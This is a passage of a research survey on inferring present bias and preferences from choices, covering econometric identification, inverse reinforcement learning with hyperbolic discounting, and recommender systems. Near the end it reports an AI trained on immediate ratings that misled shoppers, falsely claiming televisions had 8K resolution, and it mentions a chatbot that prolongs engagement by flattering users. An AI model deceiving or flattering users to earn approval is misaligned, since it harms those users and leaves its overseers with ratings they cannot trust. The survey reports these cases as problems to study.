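- people follow the same rule in every period;
- at least two states give the same utility from every action today but lead to different futures.

The researcher has to observe choices and changes of state over at least two periods.

Fang and Wang's argument that β and δ have separate effects starts from a conflict between a person's present and future selves. A sophisticated person and an exponential discounter with discount factor βδ give the same weight to next period, but only the sophisticated person disagrees with what she will do then, and she takes this into account today. In Fang and Wang's equations, b, β and δ appear in the combinations bδ, (1 − b)δ and b/β. Someone who knew all three combinations could add the first two to get δ, then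 work out b and β.

Rewards and discounting are harder to infer from choices when people are naive about their own future behaviour. A sophisticated person correctly predicts her later choices, so the researcher can learn what she expected by observing them. A naive person acts on a wrong forecast, which the researcher can't observe in her choices and has to reconstruct from the model.

Fang and Wang applied the method to women deciding whether to have a mammogram. The discomfort comes at once, and the benefit is a lower chance of dying or being in bad health two years later. For their exclusion restriction, they used variables such as whether the woman's mother was still alive or had died after the age of 70, which they assumed affects a woman's future health but not how unpleasant she finds the test. They estimated β at about 0.72 and b at about 0.99, so the women were present-biased and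 almost completely unaware of it. The assumption about mothers is open to doubt, because a woman whose mother died young may find the test more frightening.

### An objection to the proof

Fang and Wang (2015) claimed to have proved that, given enough exclusion restrictions, the data determine all the parameters in almost every case. Abbring and Daljord (2019) argued in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* that this claim has no implications for whether the data determine the parameters.

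The problem is the meaning of "almost every case". In Fang and Wang's proof, a claim holds in almost every case if the exceptions have no area (or its equivalent in higher dimensions). The model has more equations than unknowns, so it can produce only a small part of the data sets one could imagine. In Abbring and Daljord's example, two measurements, b₁ and b₂, both equal a single unknown, a, so the only possible data are pairs with b₁ = b₂. On a graph of all pairs, these form a line, which has no area. But every data set the model can produce is one of the exceptions, so the claim covers none of them.

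In this example, the data do determine a. In Abbring and Daljord's other example, three measurements all equal a₁ + a₂, so they determine the sum but not a₁ or a₂ separately. The claim of identification in almost every case is formally true of both examples, so it has no bearing on whether data determine the parameters. The second example also resembles the problem with present bias. If a₁ and a₂ are the logarithms of β and δ, each measurement gives the logarithm of βδ, and the second and third measurements add no information.

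Abbring and Daljord did not prove that Fang and Wang's parameters are unidentified. In their later paper with Iskhakov, they say that their own results possibly support identification in that model. The estimates of 0.72 and 0.99 may therefore be sound, but Fang and Wang did not prove that other values would fit the same choices less well. (Schneider describes the comment more strongly, as showing that the exclusion restriction is not sufficient for identification.)

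### Identified but hard to estimate

Abbring and colleagues started again with the simpler case of sophisticated people. They assume a finite number of states and actions, independent shocks with a known distribution, and people who know the true probabilities of future states. They also set the utility of one action to zero in every state and period. They treat a finite horizon first, then extend the analysis to an infinite one.

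Present bias adds one more unknown to Magnac and Thesmar's problem. Without exclusion restrictions, exactly one set of utilities fits the choices for any β and δ (their Theorem 1). Two suitable exclusion restrictions give two polynomial equations in β and δ. These have a finite number of solutions, and the maximum depends on the number of periods or states. In this sense the discount factors are usually identified, though more than one pair may fit.

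They are still hard to estimate. Suppose that a smoker's choice next period has no effect on the period after it, which keeps the algebra short. She hears some news that makes abstaining today more valuable, by A next period and by B the period after. Her log odds of abstaining today rise by

βδ(A + δB).

With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the response to news with A = 1 and B = 0.5 is an increase of 0.981, and the response to news with A = 0.8 and B = 0.6 is an increase of 0.911. A researcher who knew both figures exactly could divide one by the other to eliminate β, solve for δ and then find β. But if she measured the second response as 0.900, an error of just over 1 percent, she would conclude that β and δ are both 0.83. Her estimate of βδ would still be 0.69, close to the true value of 0.67.

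Abbring and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations of a three-period model. The product βδ is easy to estimate precisely, but β and δ separately are not, because they play nearly interchangeable roles in the equations. They also report the pattern in data on margarine purchases. Daljord died in 2020, and the version his co-authors posted in 2025 omits the margarine estimates because they no longer had access to the data, so others can check only the simulations.

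Abbring and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the kind of evidence used. Exclusion restrictions let researchers measure how strongly people respond to changes in the future, but present bias is distinctive because it leads people to reverse their own plans. Abbring and colleagues therefore suggest looking for people willing to restrict their own future choices, as the Philippine smokers did by signing the bank's contract, but they knew of no study that had formally used such willingness to identify a dynamic discrete choice model.

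### Rewards that stay ambiguous when the discounting is known

The econometric results concern unknown discount factors. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, instead asked what an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts could learn about that person's rewards from their choices. Some earlier algorithms had allowed for hyperbolic discounting, but nobody had worked out how far a hyperbolic discounter's choices determine their rewards.

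They illustrate time inconsistency with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1 to her, exercising is worth −16, and the later benefits are worth 30. At the start and again at the gym, she can go home instead, which is worth 0. She multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she wants to do it. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

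Her choice depends on how she handles this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the plan she preferred at the start, so she joins and exercises. A naive person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she never joins and saves the fee. With exponential discounting, all three would behave the same way. The naive and sophisticated types correspond to those in the smoking models. The resolute type has no counterpart there, because she behaves as though she could bind her later selves without giving anything up.

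Skalse and Abate then build a Boltzmann version of each type, who usually takes the action her type considers best but sometimes takes another. They assume the environment is episodic, meaning it always ends within a fixed number of steps, because otherwise the total value of a hyperbolic discounter's rewards can be infinite. The observer knows the discount function, the temperature, how actions lead from state to state, and the probability of every action in every state.

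Even then, many reward functions fit. Let Q(s,a) be the value that a sophisticated person places on action a in state s, given what she will really do later. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when

Q₂(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) − Φ(s)

for every state and action, where Φ(s) is any number that depends only on the state (Theorem 6). Theorem 7 is the same result for naive people, with the value calculated from what they expect to do. The reason is the one behind Magnac and Thesmar's result. Choices depend on differences, so nobody can detect a change that makes every action in a state better or worse by the same amount. The free number for each state plays the same part as the unknown utility of the reference action. Skalse and Abate have no exact result of this kind for resolute people, whose behaviour in a state can depend on how long they took to reach it.

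This ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to predict what the person will do in the same environment, since all the reward functions that fit give the same prediction. It matters if the observer wants to use the rewards with a different discount function, as economists do when they set β to 1 to judge a present-biased smoker's welfare by her long-run preferences.

In the gym example, suppose the reward for joining rises by 20, and the rewards for exercising and for going home once she is at the gym both fall by 40. Seen from the start, these changes cancel, because she gives the next step a weight of one half. At the gym, both options are worse by 40, so her choice between them does not change. All three types therefore behave as before. But the advice changes if an observer bases it on exponential discounting with a factor of 0.95. Joining and exercising is worth 10.9 with the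 original rewards, so she should join, but −7.1 with the altered rewards, so she should stay away. Because she behaves the same way in both cases, the observer cannot tell from her behaviour which advice is right.

Skalse and Abate use this device to prove that the problem arises almost everywhere (Theorem 9). Suppose that in some state a person's action affects the chance of reaching a later non-terminal state, and that the observer wants to apply a discount function that weights the next step differently from the person's own. Then for any true reward function, another explains the person's behaviour equally well but implies different behaviour under the new discount function. This second reward function can also make a different policy best under exponential discounting. A present-biased smoker gives next period a weight of βδ, while her long-run preferences give it δ, so the result applies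 to her whenever β is below 1, provided that her life fits the episodic model.

Theorem 8 covers discount functions that first differ further in the future, but it shows only that the problem arises in some environment. In the proof, a person chooses between ending the episode at once and following a path with no further choices. If the reward for ending it rises by 10, and the reward at step t of the path rises by 10 divided by the discount weight for step t, she values both options 10 more than before, so she behaves the same. Someone with a different weight for step t would value the two changes differently.

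### How much the theorems rule out

Both theorems prove that a misleading reward function exists, but not that it is plausible. In the altered gym example, going home has a reward of −40 from the gym and 0 from the street, and joining is pleasurable in itself. Most observers would reject this reward function without any data, just as an economist would reject a model in which a smoker enjoys paying for cigarettes.

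Sensible restrictions remove some of the ambiguity but not always enough. Suppose the observer knows that going home is worth 0 from anywhere and that joining costs 1. If the person is sophisticated, her behaviour still fits a version in which exercise is a pleasure worth 4 that does 10 units of harm later, because both versions give exercise the same value when she chooses: 4 − 10/2 = −1 = −16 + 30/2. The observer cannot tell whether exercise is an investment that she fails to make or a vice that she resists. A naive person's choice would usually reveal which it is, because she would usually join if exercise were an investment, expecting to go through with it, and usually stay away if it were a vice.

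So far, the observer has known how the person discounts. In the smoking problem the observer does not know this, which adds another explanation. An exponential discounter with a discount factor of 0.5 also values exercising at −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 when at the gym, and also sees no point in joining. The table shows three people who make the same choices, with the same probability of each mistake.

| Person | Exercise now | Effect later | Value at the gym, to her | Value by patient standards (factor 0.95) |
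|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter | −16 | +30 | −1 | 12.5 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter | +4 | −10 | −1 | −5.5 |
| Exponential discounter, factor 0.5 | −16 | +30 | −1 | 12.5, but she does not share these standards |

Only the first would thank someone for making her exercise. The first and third differ in the same way as consumers A and B in the smoking example. The second also differs from the first, even though they discount identically. An observer who wants to help has to detect both differences.

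The quadratic utility function in the smoking model also restricts rewards, much more tightly than most restrictions in this literature. It rules out nearly all of the strange alternatives that the theorems allow, but prices and consumption alone still do not determine consumer A's β.

### Preferences and the flaws in pursuing them

Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows whether the person being watched is naive or sophisticated. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered an observer who does not know the behavioural model. They showed that this observer cannot use behaviour alone to separate what a person wants from the flaws in how they pursue it.

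A smoker illustrates the difficulty. She may like smoking and be good at getting what she likes. She may hate it and be so bad at pursuing her aims that she always does the opposite of what would achieve them. Or she may have no preferences and smoke from habit. If an observer may assume any flaw in how she makes decisions, all three explanations fit everything she has done. The second will also fit everything she does in future, since reversing both her preferences and her way of acting on them leaves every choice unchanged. Preferring simple explanations does not help much, because each of these takes only one sentence to state.

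One reply is that an observer doesn't have to rely on behaviour alone. She already knows a good deal about people, including that they do not systematically seek out what they hate, and she can ask them what they want. Once she assumes that a smoker discounts in one of a few familiar ways, she can rule out the perverse explanation, and the remaining question is much narrower. Magnac and Thesmar's results partly support this reply, because a researcher with several exclusion restrictions can find out that her assumptions conflict with the data.

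The reply shows that choices can resolve some ambiguities but not others, although it still leaves a need for assumptions that choices cannot test. Some choices, such as paying to put next week's cigarettes out of reach, distinguish a present-biased smoker from an impatient one, but no choice could distinguish a smoker who likes cigarettes from one who hates them and always acts against her own wishes.

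## 2015 to 2026: what a value learner can conclude from a record of smoking

A value learner is a computer system that infers what a person wants from what she does, often so that it can choose or act for her. If it mistook consumer A for consumer B, it would conclude that she smokes as much as she thinks she should, and it would help her keep smoking.

### How present bias can look like a smaller harm

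In the earlier example, the smoker has β = 0.7 and δ = 1, and her pleasure from smoking varies evenly between 0 and 20 from week to week. Each cigarette does her 10 units of harm one period later, so she smokes when the pleasure exceeds 7. If a learner can measure the pleasure but has to infer the harm, and it assumes that β and δ are both 1, it will conclude from this threshold that a cigarette does her 7 units of harm.

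The learner predicts her smoking perfectly, including that if the price goes up by 1, she will smoke only when the pleasure exceeds 8. But it treats every cigarette that gives her between 7 and 10 units of pleasure as a gain, when it is a loss by her long-run preferences. These make up 23 percent of the cigarettes she smokes, and the learner values them at an average gain of 1.5 units each instead of an average loss of 1.5.

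A delayed reward for abstaining would expose an error in the learner's model. With a reward of 2 units, she abstains whenever the pleasure of smoking is below 8.4, while the learner predicts that she will abstain whenever it is below 9. But the learner can correct its predictions by revising its estimates of the harm to 10 and of her δ to 0.7. It would then model her as impatient and still count exactly the same cigarettes as worth smoking.

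The error appears only when she chooses for the future. Her present bias doesn't affect her decision this week about next week's cigarette, so she turns down any cigarette worth less than 10, but both versions of the learner predict that she will accept any worth more than 7. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman gave the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They warned that a model might predict this person's behavior well and still fail to identify what the person values.

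### Consumer A or consumer B?

Now suppose that the learner allows for present bias and must decide whether the smoker is A or B. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies its starting odds in favour of A by the probability of the new data if the smoker is A, divided by their probability if she is B. A's response to a price rise is the same as B's, whether the rise is due now or next period, so the ratio is 1 for data of this kind. A learner that starts at 4 to 1 in favour of A will still be at 4 to 1 after a million such observations.

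The learner may have good reasons to start at 4 to 1, such as other evidence that few people are as impatient as B, but none of that confidence comes from the smoker's behaviour.

Responses to price rises announced two periods ahead do help the learner distinguish A from B, but slowly. A cuts back by 0.348 and B by 0.306. Suppose each estimate of this response has a standard error of 0.15, about the same relative precision as in the enacted-tax study. Even an estimate of exactly 0.348 would be only 1.04 times as likely with A as with B, which would raise the learner's probability for A from 50 to 51 percent.

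To combine many estimates, it is easier to add the natural logarithms of these ratios, which are measured in nats. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each estimate adds an average of

gap² / (2 × standard error²) = 0.042² / (2 × 0.15²) = 0.039 nats

in favour of the true hypothesis. Starting from even odds, the learner needs about 77 estimates to reach 20 to 1 on average, and each would have to come from a study as informative as the one on American tax rises.

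Because the errors are random, 77 estimates would often be too few. If the smoker is A, the total after 77 estimates has a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of about 2.5. The learner would fall short of 20 to 1 about half the time, and about one time in nine it would still think B more likely. It would need about 270 estimates to have a 95 percent chance of reaching 20 to 1. This calculation also assumes that the learner knows exactly how A and B would respond and that the smoker must be one of them.

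A company could collect better data than a study of tax rises can. An online shop, for example, might announce price rises to randomly chosen customers, with different periods of notice. If it reduced the standard error to 0.01, a single estimate would provide an average of 8.8 nats of evidence, more than enough to settle whether the customers were like A or like B, though it would not show how present-biased they were.

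### When the two smokers need different help

The learner has to act on these odds when, for example, it can block tomorrow's cigarette purchases. The cigarette in the earlier example gives 8 units of pleasure and 10 of later harm. The evening before, the present-biased smoker would gain 1.4 units from a block, and the impatient time-consistent smoker would lose 0.7. If the learner weights both smokers' gains and losses equally, it should block the purchase when its estimate of the chance that the smoker is present-biased is above one in three.

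A learner that observes only how the smoker responds to current and next-period prices has no evidence about which side of that line she is on. Whether it imposes the block therefore depends on the prior its designers chose. It would impose the block if it started with even odds, but not if it started with odds of 1 to 4.

The value learner can do much better if the smoker asks for the block herself. Suppose, for illustration, that a sophisticated present-biased smoker would ask on one evening in ten, and a time-consistent smoker on one in a hundred, perhaps to please her husband. One request then multiplies the odds that she is present-biased rather than time-consistent by 10. That is 2.3 nats of evidence, the same amount as 59 estimates of the response to a price rise two periods away would provide.

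If she makes no request, the odds fall only from 1 to 0.91, so the learner can infer very little, as when someone refuses the Philippine bank's contract.

How strongly a request indicates present bias depends on how often time-consistent people would make one for other reasons. If they did so one evening in twenty, a request would only double the odds of present bias. This evidence is also limited to smokers who foresee their own weakness, because a naive smoker would benefit from the block just as much but would not ask for it. Similarly, the method that Abbring and colleagues developed does not readily extend to people who are even partly naive.

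### Inferring bias from the route a person takes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built an early system that infers preferences and time inconsistency together. Their learner considers many possible people, who differ in

- how much they value each outcome;
- what they believe about the world;
- whether they are time-consistent, naive or sophisticated;
- how steeply they discount the future;
- how often they choose at random.

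For each possible person, the value learner calculates how likely she would have been to do what the observed person did. It then uses Bayes' rule to give each possible person a probability.

The simulated people follow the Boltzmann rule, so they usually take the action they value most. They give an outcome t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κt), where κ measures how steeply they discount. A naive person expects her later self to keep measuring delays from today, while a sophisticated one knows that her later self will measure them from that later date.

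The test world is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes one of the doughnut shops on the way, and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids that shop and reaches the café.

Alice's route is informative because her preference changes along the way. Suppose a doughnut gives 10 units of pleasure on arrival and does 10 units of harm one step later. The café gives only a benefit of 6 units, one step after arrival. The doughnut shop is four steps from the start and the café is six. With κ = 1, Alice at first values the doughnut at 10/5 − 10/6 = 0.33 and the café at 6/8 = 0.75, so she sets off for the café. One step from the doughnut shop, she values the doughnut at 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 and the café at 6/5 = 1.20, so she goes in for the doughnut.

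An exponential discounter would not change her mind on the way, and if she had wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the other, closer branch. Evans and colleagues' learner infers from Alice's walk that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

The learner's inference can therefore differ from a simple count of choices. In one test, the same person went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking Beth's detour on the café trip. The learner inferred a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A learner that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the detour as random.

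The figure of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it would be higher under a prior that people rarely act at random. Three walks are also very little data, and the result mainly shows that a detour can outweigh a larger number of visits.

Evans and colleagues checked their learner against people's judgements. They told 120 people that the person in the grid knew which shops were open, and showed them earlier walks on which she had gone straight to the café. These participants rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Two smaller groups, of 31 and 40 people, wrote their own explanations without this background. They more often suggested that Alice hadn't known about the closer doughnut shop, or that Beth had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The learner also ranked mistaken beliefs and simple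 preferences above time inconsistency.

Another 50 people saw the three walks, and 54 percent judged that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this may not be a majority. These comparisons show that the learner's inferences resemble people's. They can't show whether either are correct, because the person in the grid had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority.

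The learner could detect the bias because the data included choices that each person made while still at a distance from the temptation. Alice's first steps revealed her plan, and Beth took a detour to keep to hers. If the data had shown only where each of them ate, Alice would have looked like someone who likes doughnuts. A monthly total of cigarettes has the same limitation, because it shows only how much a person smoked. A record that also showed a smoker taking a longer walk to work to avoid the shop where she buys cigarettes would be more like Beth's.

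### What time spent on a platform reveals

Companies that recommend videos or posts have far more data than any study of smoking, but most of it records what people did in the moment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how such data can mislead even a platform that wants only to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest wanted it taken away.

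In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two systems control a platform's user. One is impulsive and moves on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. The other looks ahead, knows about the first, and decides whether to open the platform at all. The researchers treat the second system's preferences as the user's real ones, much as economists use long-run preferences to judge a smoker's welfare.

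Let v be the average value of an item to the user while she still wants more, and W the value of what she could have done with the time. After each item, there is a chance c that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, there is a chance u after each item that impulse carries her on to the next one anyway. The average session then lasts

1/(1 − c) + u/(1 − u)

items, and its average net benefit to her is

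(v − W)/(1 − c) − uW/(1 − u).

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she consumes after she would rather have left. If the net benefit is negative, she stays away.

The table shows what happens when v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | Chance she wants more, c | Pull of impulse, u | Average session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
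| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 items | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 items | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 items | 0 |
| Beyond her limit | 0.8 | 0.9 | She stays away | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the average session from 5 items to 8, but one raises the benefit to the user by more than half and the other cuts it by more than half. If a platform kept making its content harder to put down, the user's sessions would grow until they did her no good, and then she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only u, the content that maximises time spent always gives the user a net benefit of zero.

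More detailed records of session length don't solve the problem, because in this model exchanging c and u leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. With v = 6 and W = 1, a user with c = 0.8 and u = 0.2 gains 24.75 from an average session and one with c = 0.2 and u = 0.8 gains 2.25, but session lengths can't distinguish them. They are like A and B in this respect, except that no period of notice would separate them.

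The two users' decisions to visit the platform could distinguish them. If a better alternative raised W from 1 to 1.5, the second user would stop opening the platform and the first would continue. The forward-looking system chooses whether to visit before temptation begins, so this choice has the same advantage as Alice's first steps. This assumes that people do not open the platform on impulse, which seems doubtful for a phone app.

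Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish this pull from addiction in Becker and Murphy's sense, where past consumption changes later enjoyment. In the basic Kleinberg model, nothing carries over from one item to the next, so it captures the smoker's internal conflict but not her addictive stock. A value learner for cigarettes would need to model both.

### Users who try to teach the system

A person who knows that a system learns from her behaviour may change how she acts to influence it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to engage with each recommendation but, once engaged, cannot control how long she stays. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will keep her engaged longest.

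Suppose a tempting video holds a user for 10 minutes on average and a more rewarding one for 5. If she always accepts the rewarding video, the algorithm will choose to show it only when she accepts the tempting one less than half the time. By refusing the tempting video, she gives up some value now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Less farsighted users end up serving the algorithm's goal. Giving users a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show that they don't want something, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to look.

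The same user might therefore leave two quite different records, depending on whether she thinks teaching the algorithm is worthwhile. Shirali's result is theoretical and assumes that the algorithm correctly infers its users' strategies. It applies to any system that benefits from longer use. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings while delaying their progress.

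### Comparing choices with ratings

Another approach is to ask people to rate what they chose. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that each film or video has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value. In their model, the user's choices and ratings both depend on weighted averages of the two, but enrichment has more weight in ratings because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

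Suppose that enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in a user's choices and 0.75 in her ratings, close to the typical values in the paper's simulations. A documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and a cat video has 2 and 9. Her choice scores are 3.5 for the documentary and 7.25 for the cat video, so she watches the cat video. Her rating scores are 6.5 and 3.75, so she rates the documentary higher. A learner given the weights could recover the enrichment exactly by tripling the rating score, subtracting the choice score and halving the result, which gives (3 × 6.5 − 3.5)/2 = 8 for the documentary and (3 × 3.75 − 7.25)/2 = 2 for the cat video.

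The learner does not know the weights and cannot infer them from the two scores for one item. The same scores would result if her ratings reflected only enrichment and her choices reflected only temptation, with an enrichment of 6.5 for the documentary and 3.75 for the cat video. Anwar and colleagues therefore fit many users and items together and assume that a few underlying features explain everyone's tastes.

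In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, their recommender gave users more enrichment than four simpler ones, including one that used only clicks and one that used only ratings. When users had tempting but worthless alternatives elsewhere, recommendations based on clicks did better than those based on ratings. Recommending only worthy items drove users away. A learner designed to help a smoker has the same difficulty, because a substitute that is good for her won't help if she doesn't use it.

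The recommender also did better in a test with real film ratings from the website MovieLens. But the website had no record of which films people had chosen from a list of recommendations, so Anwar and colleagues simulated these choices. They also assumed that the ratings were free of temptation. The test shows that the method works if that assumption is right, but it could not have shown that the assumption was wrong.

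### Asking for a verdict afterwards

Developers commonly train AI assistants on people's ratings of their answers. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that this treats what users prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. A learner that sets β to 1 makes a similar assumption about smokers. The paper reviews existing research without adding new data. Many of the harms it discusses, such as the gradual loss of professional skills, could result as easily from people's failure to foresee them as from present bias.

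*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested one remedy, collecting the rating after the user has seen how things turned out. Small language models were trained to advise shoppers, and a larger model played the shopper and rated the advice. A shopper scored −1 for buying something that lacked a feature she needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product cheaply.

When the simulated shoppers rated the advice immediately, training on those ratings made them more satisfied but worse off, and their average true score eventually fell below zero. One model falsely told a shopper that two televisions had the 8K resolution she needed. When shoppers rated the advice after seeing a simulation of what they had bought, both their satisfaction and their true score rose. Liang and colleagues also report better outcomes and higher satisfaction in a study with human participants.

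These shoppers had made a factual mistake, which they recognized in hindsight. The smoker in the example knows that the cigarette will do 10 units of harm and smokes anyway. If a learner asks her afterwards whether she regrets it, her answer depends on how much weight she now gives the past pleasure. If she counts the pleasure of 8 and the harm of 10 in full, she will say yes. The impatient time-consistent smoker will also say yes if she counts both in full, even though she wanted the cigarette at every moment until the harm arrived. If either smoker gives past pleasure no weight, she will regret every cigarette, including one that gave her 15 units of pleasure.

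Stated regret therefore distinguishes present bias from impatience only if the learner has an accurate model of how people weigh the past. Asking smokers the day before whether they want to smoke tomorrow's cigarette would be more useful. The present-biased smoker would say no and the impatient one would say yes, provided that both answer honestly and nothing changes overnight.

### Limits that users set for themselves

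Few people volunteer this kind of information. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension that lets people say what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid on YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Fifteen people used it for ten days. For some, the extension asked occasional questions while they watched, and it adjusted the feed automatically. The others had to update their preferences and adjust the feed themselves.

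| | With prompts and automatic adjustment | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to stated preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

In the group without prompts, videos that people said they wanted made up a fifth of the feed and a fifth of watch time. A system that learned only from watch time could therefore barely have distinguished these videos from the rest, and would have had little basis for changing the feed. With prompts, wanted videos made up a somewhat larger share of watch time than of the feed.

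The study was very small, and some of the difference may have arisen because answering a prompt could broaden a person's stated preference to cover new kinds of video. But people made almost no changes unprompted, even though they had agreed to try a tool for controlling their feeds. Similarly, a smoker may never have set a limit on her purchases simply because nobody asked her.

How people are asked what they want also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared ordinary feeds with feeds built from what people said they wanted. When that information came from an interview, 48 percent preferred the new feed and 29 percent the ordinary one. When it came from a structured form, the split was 33 to 28 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also finds promise in ranking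 by stated preferences, as a complement to ranking by engagement. Its participants, young American adults, designed news feeds for imaginary people, so applying the results to their own feeds assumes that they want for themselves what they would choose for others.

A limit creates a further problem when the user asks to remove it. Suppose a smoker blocks tomorrow's purchases and the next day tells the system to unblock them. The system has to decide whether to follow her latest preference, an earlier one or some combination. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same question about changes in people's moral judgements. The right choice depends on why she changed her mind. The system should obey her if she has learned something new, but if she changed her mind only because she can now smoke sooner, her long-run preferences are still against smoking.

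A waiting period can help tell these cases apart. Suppose the system accepts any request to remove the block but acts on it a day later. A request can then affect only tomorrow's cigarette, which the present-biased smoker does not want, so she has no reason to ask. A smoker who has really changed her mind will still ask, and so will an impatient time-consistent one. This works even if each smoker's β is unknown, provided that a day is long enough for the temptation to count as future. The drawback is that someone with a good reason to change her mind has to wait a day.
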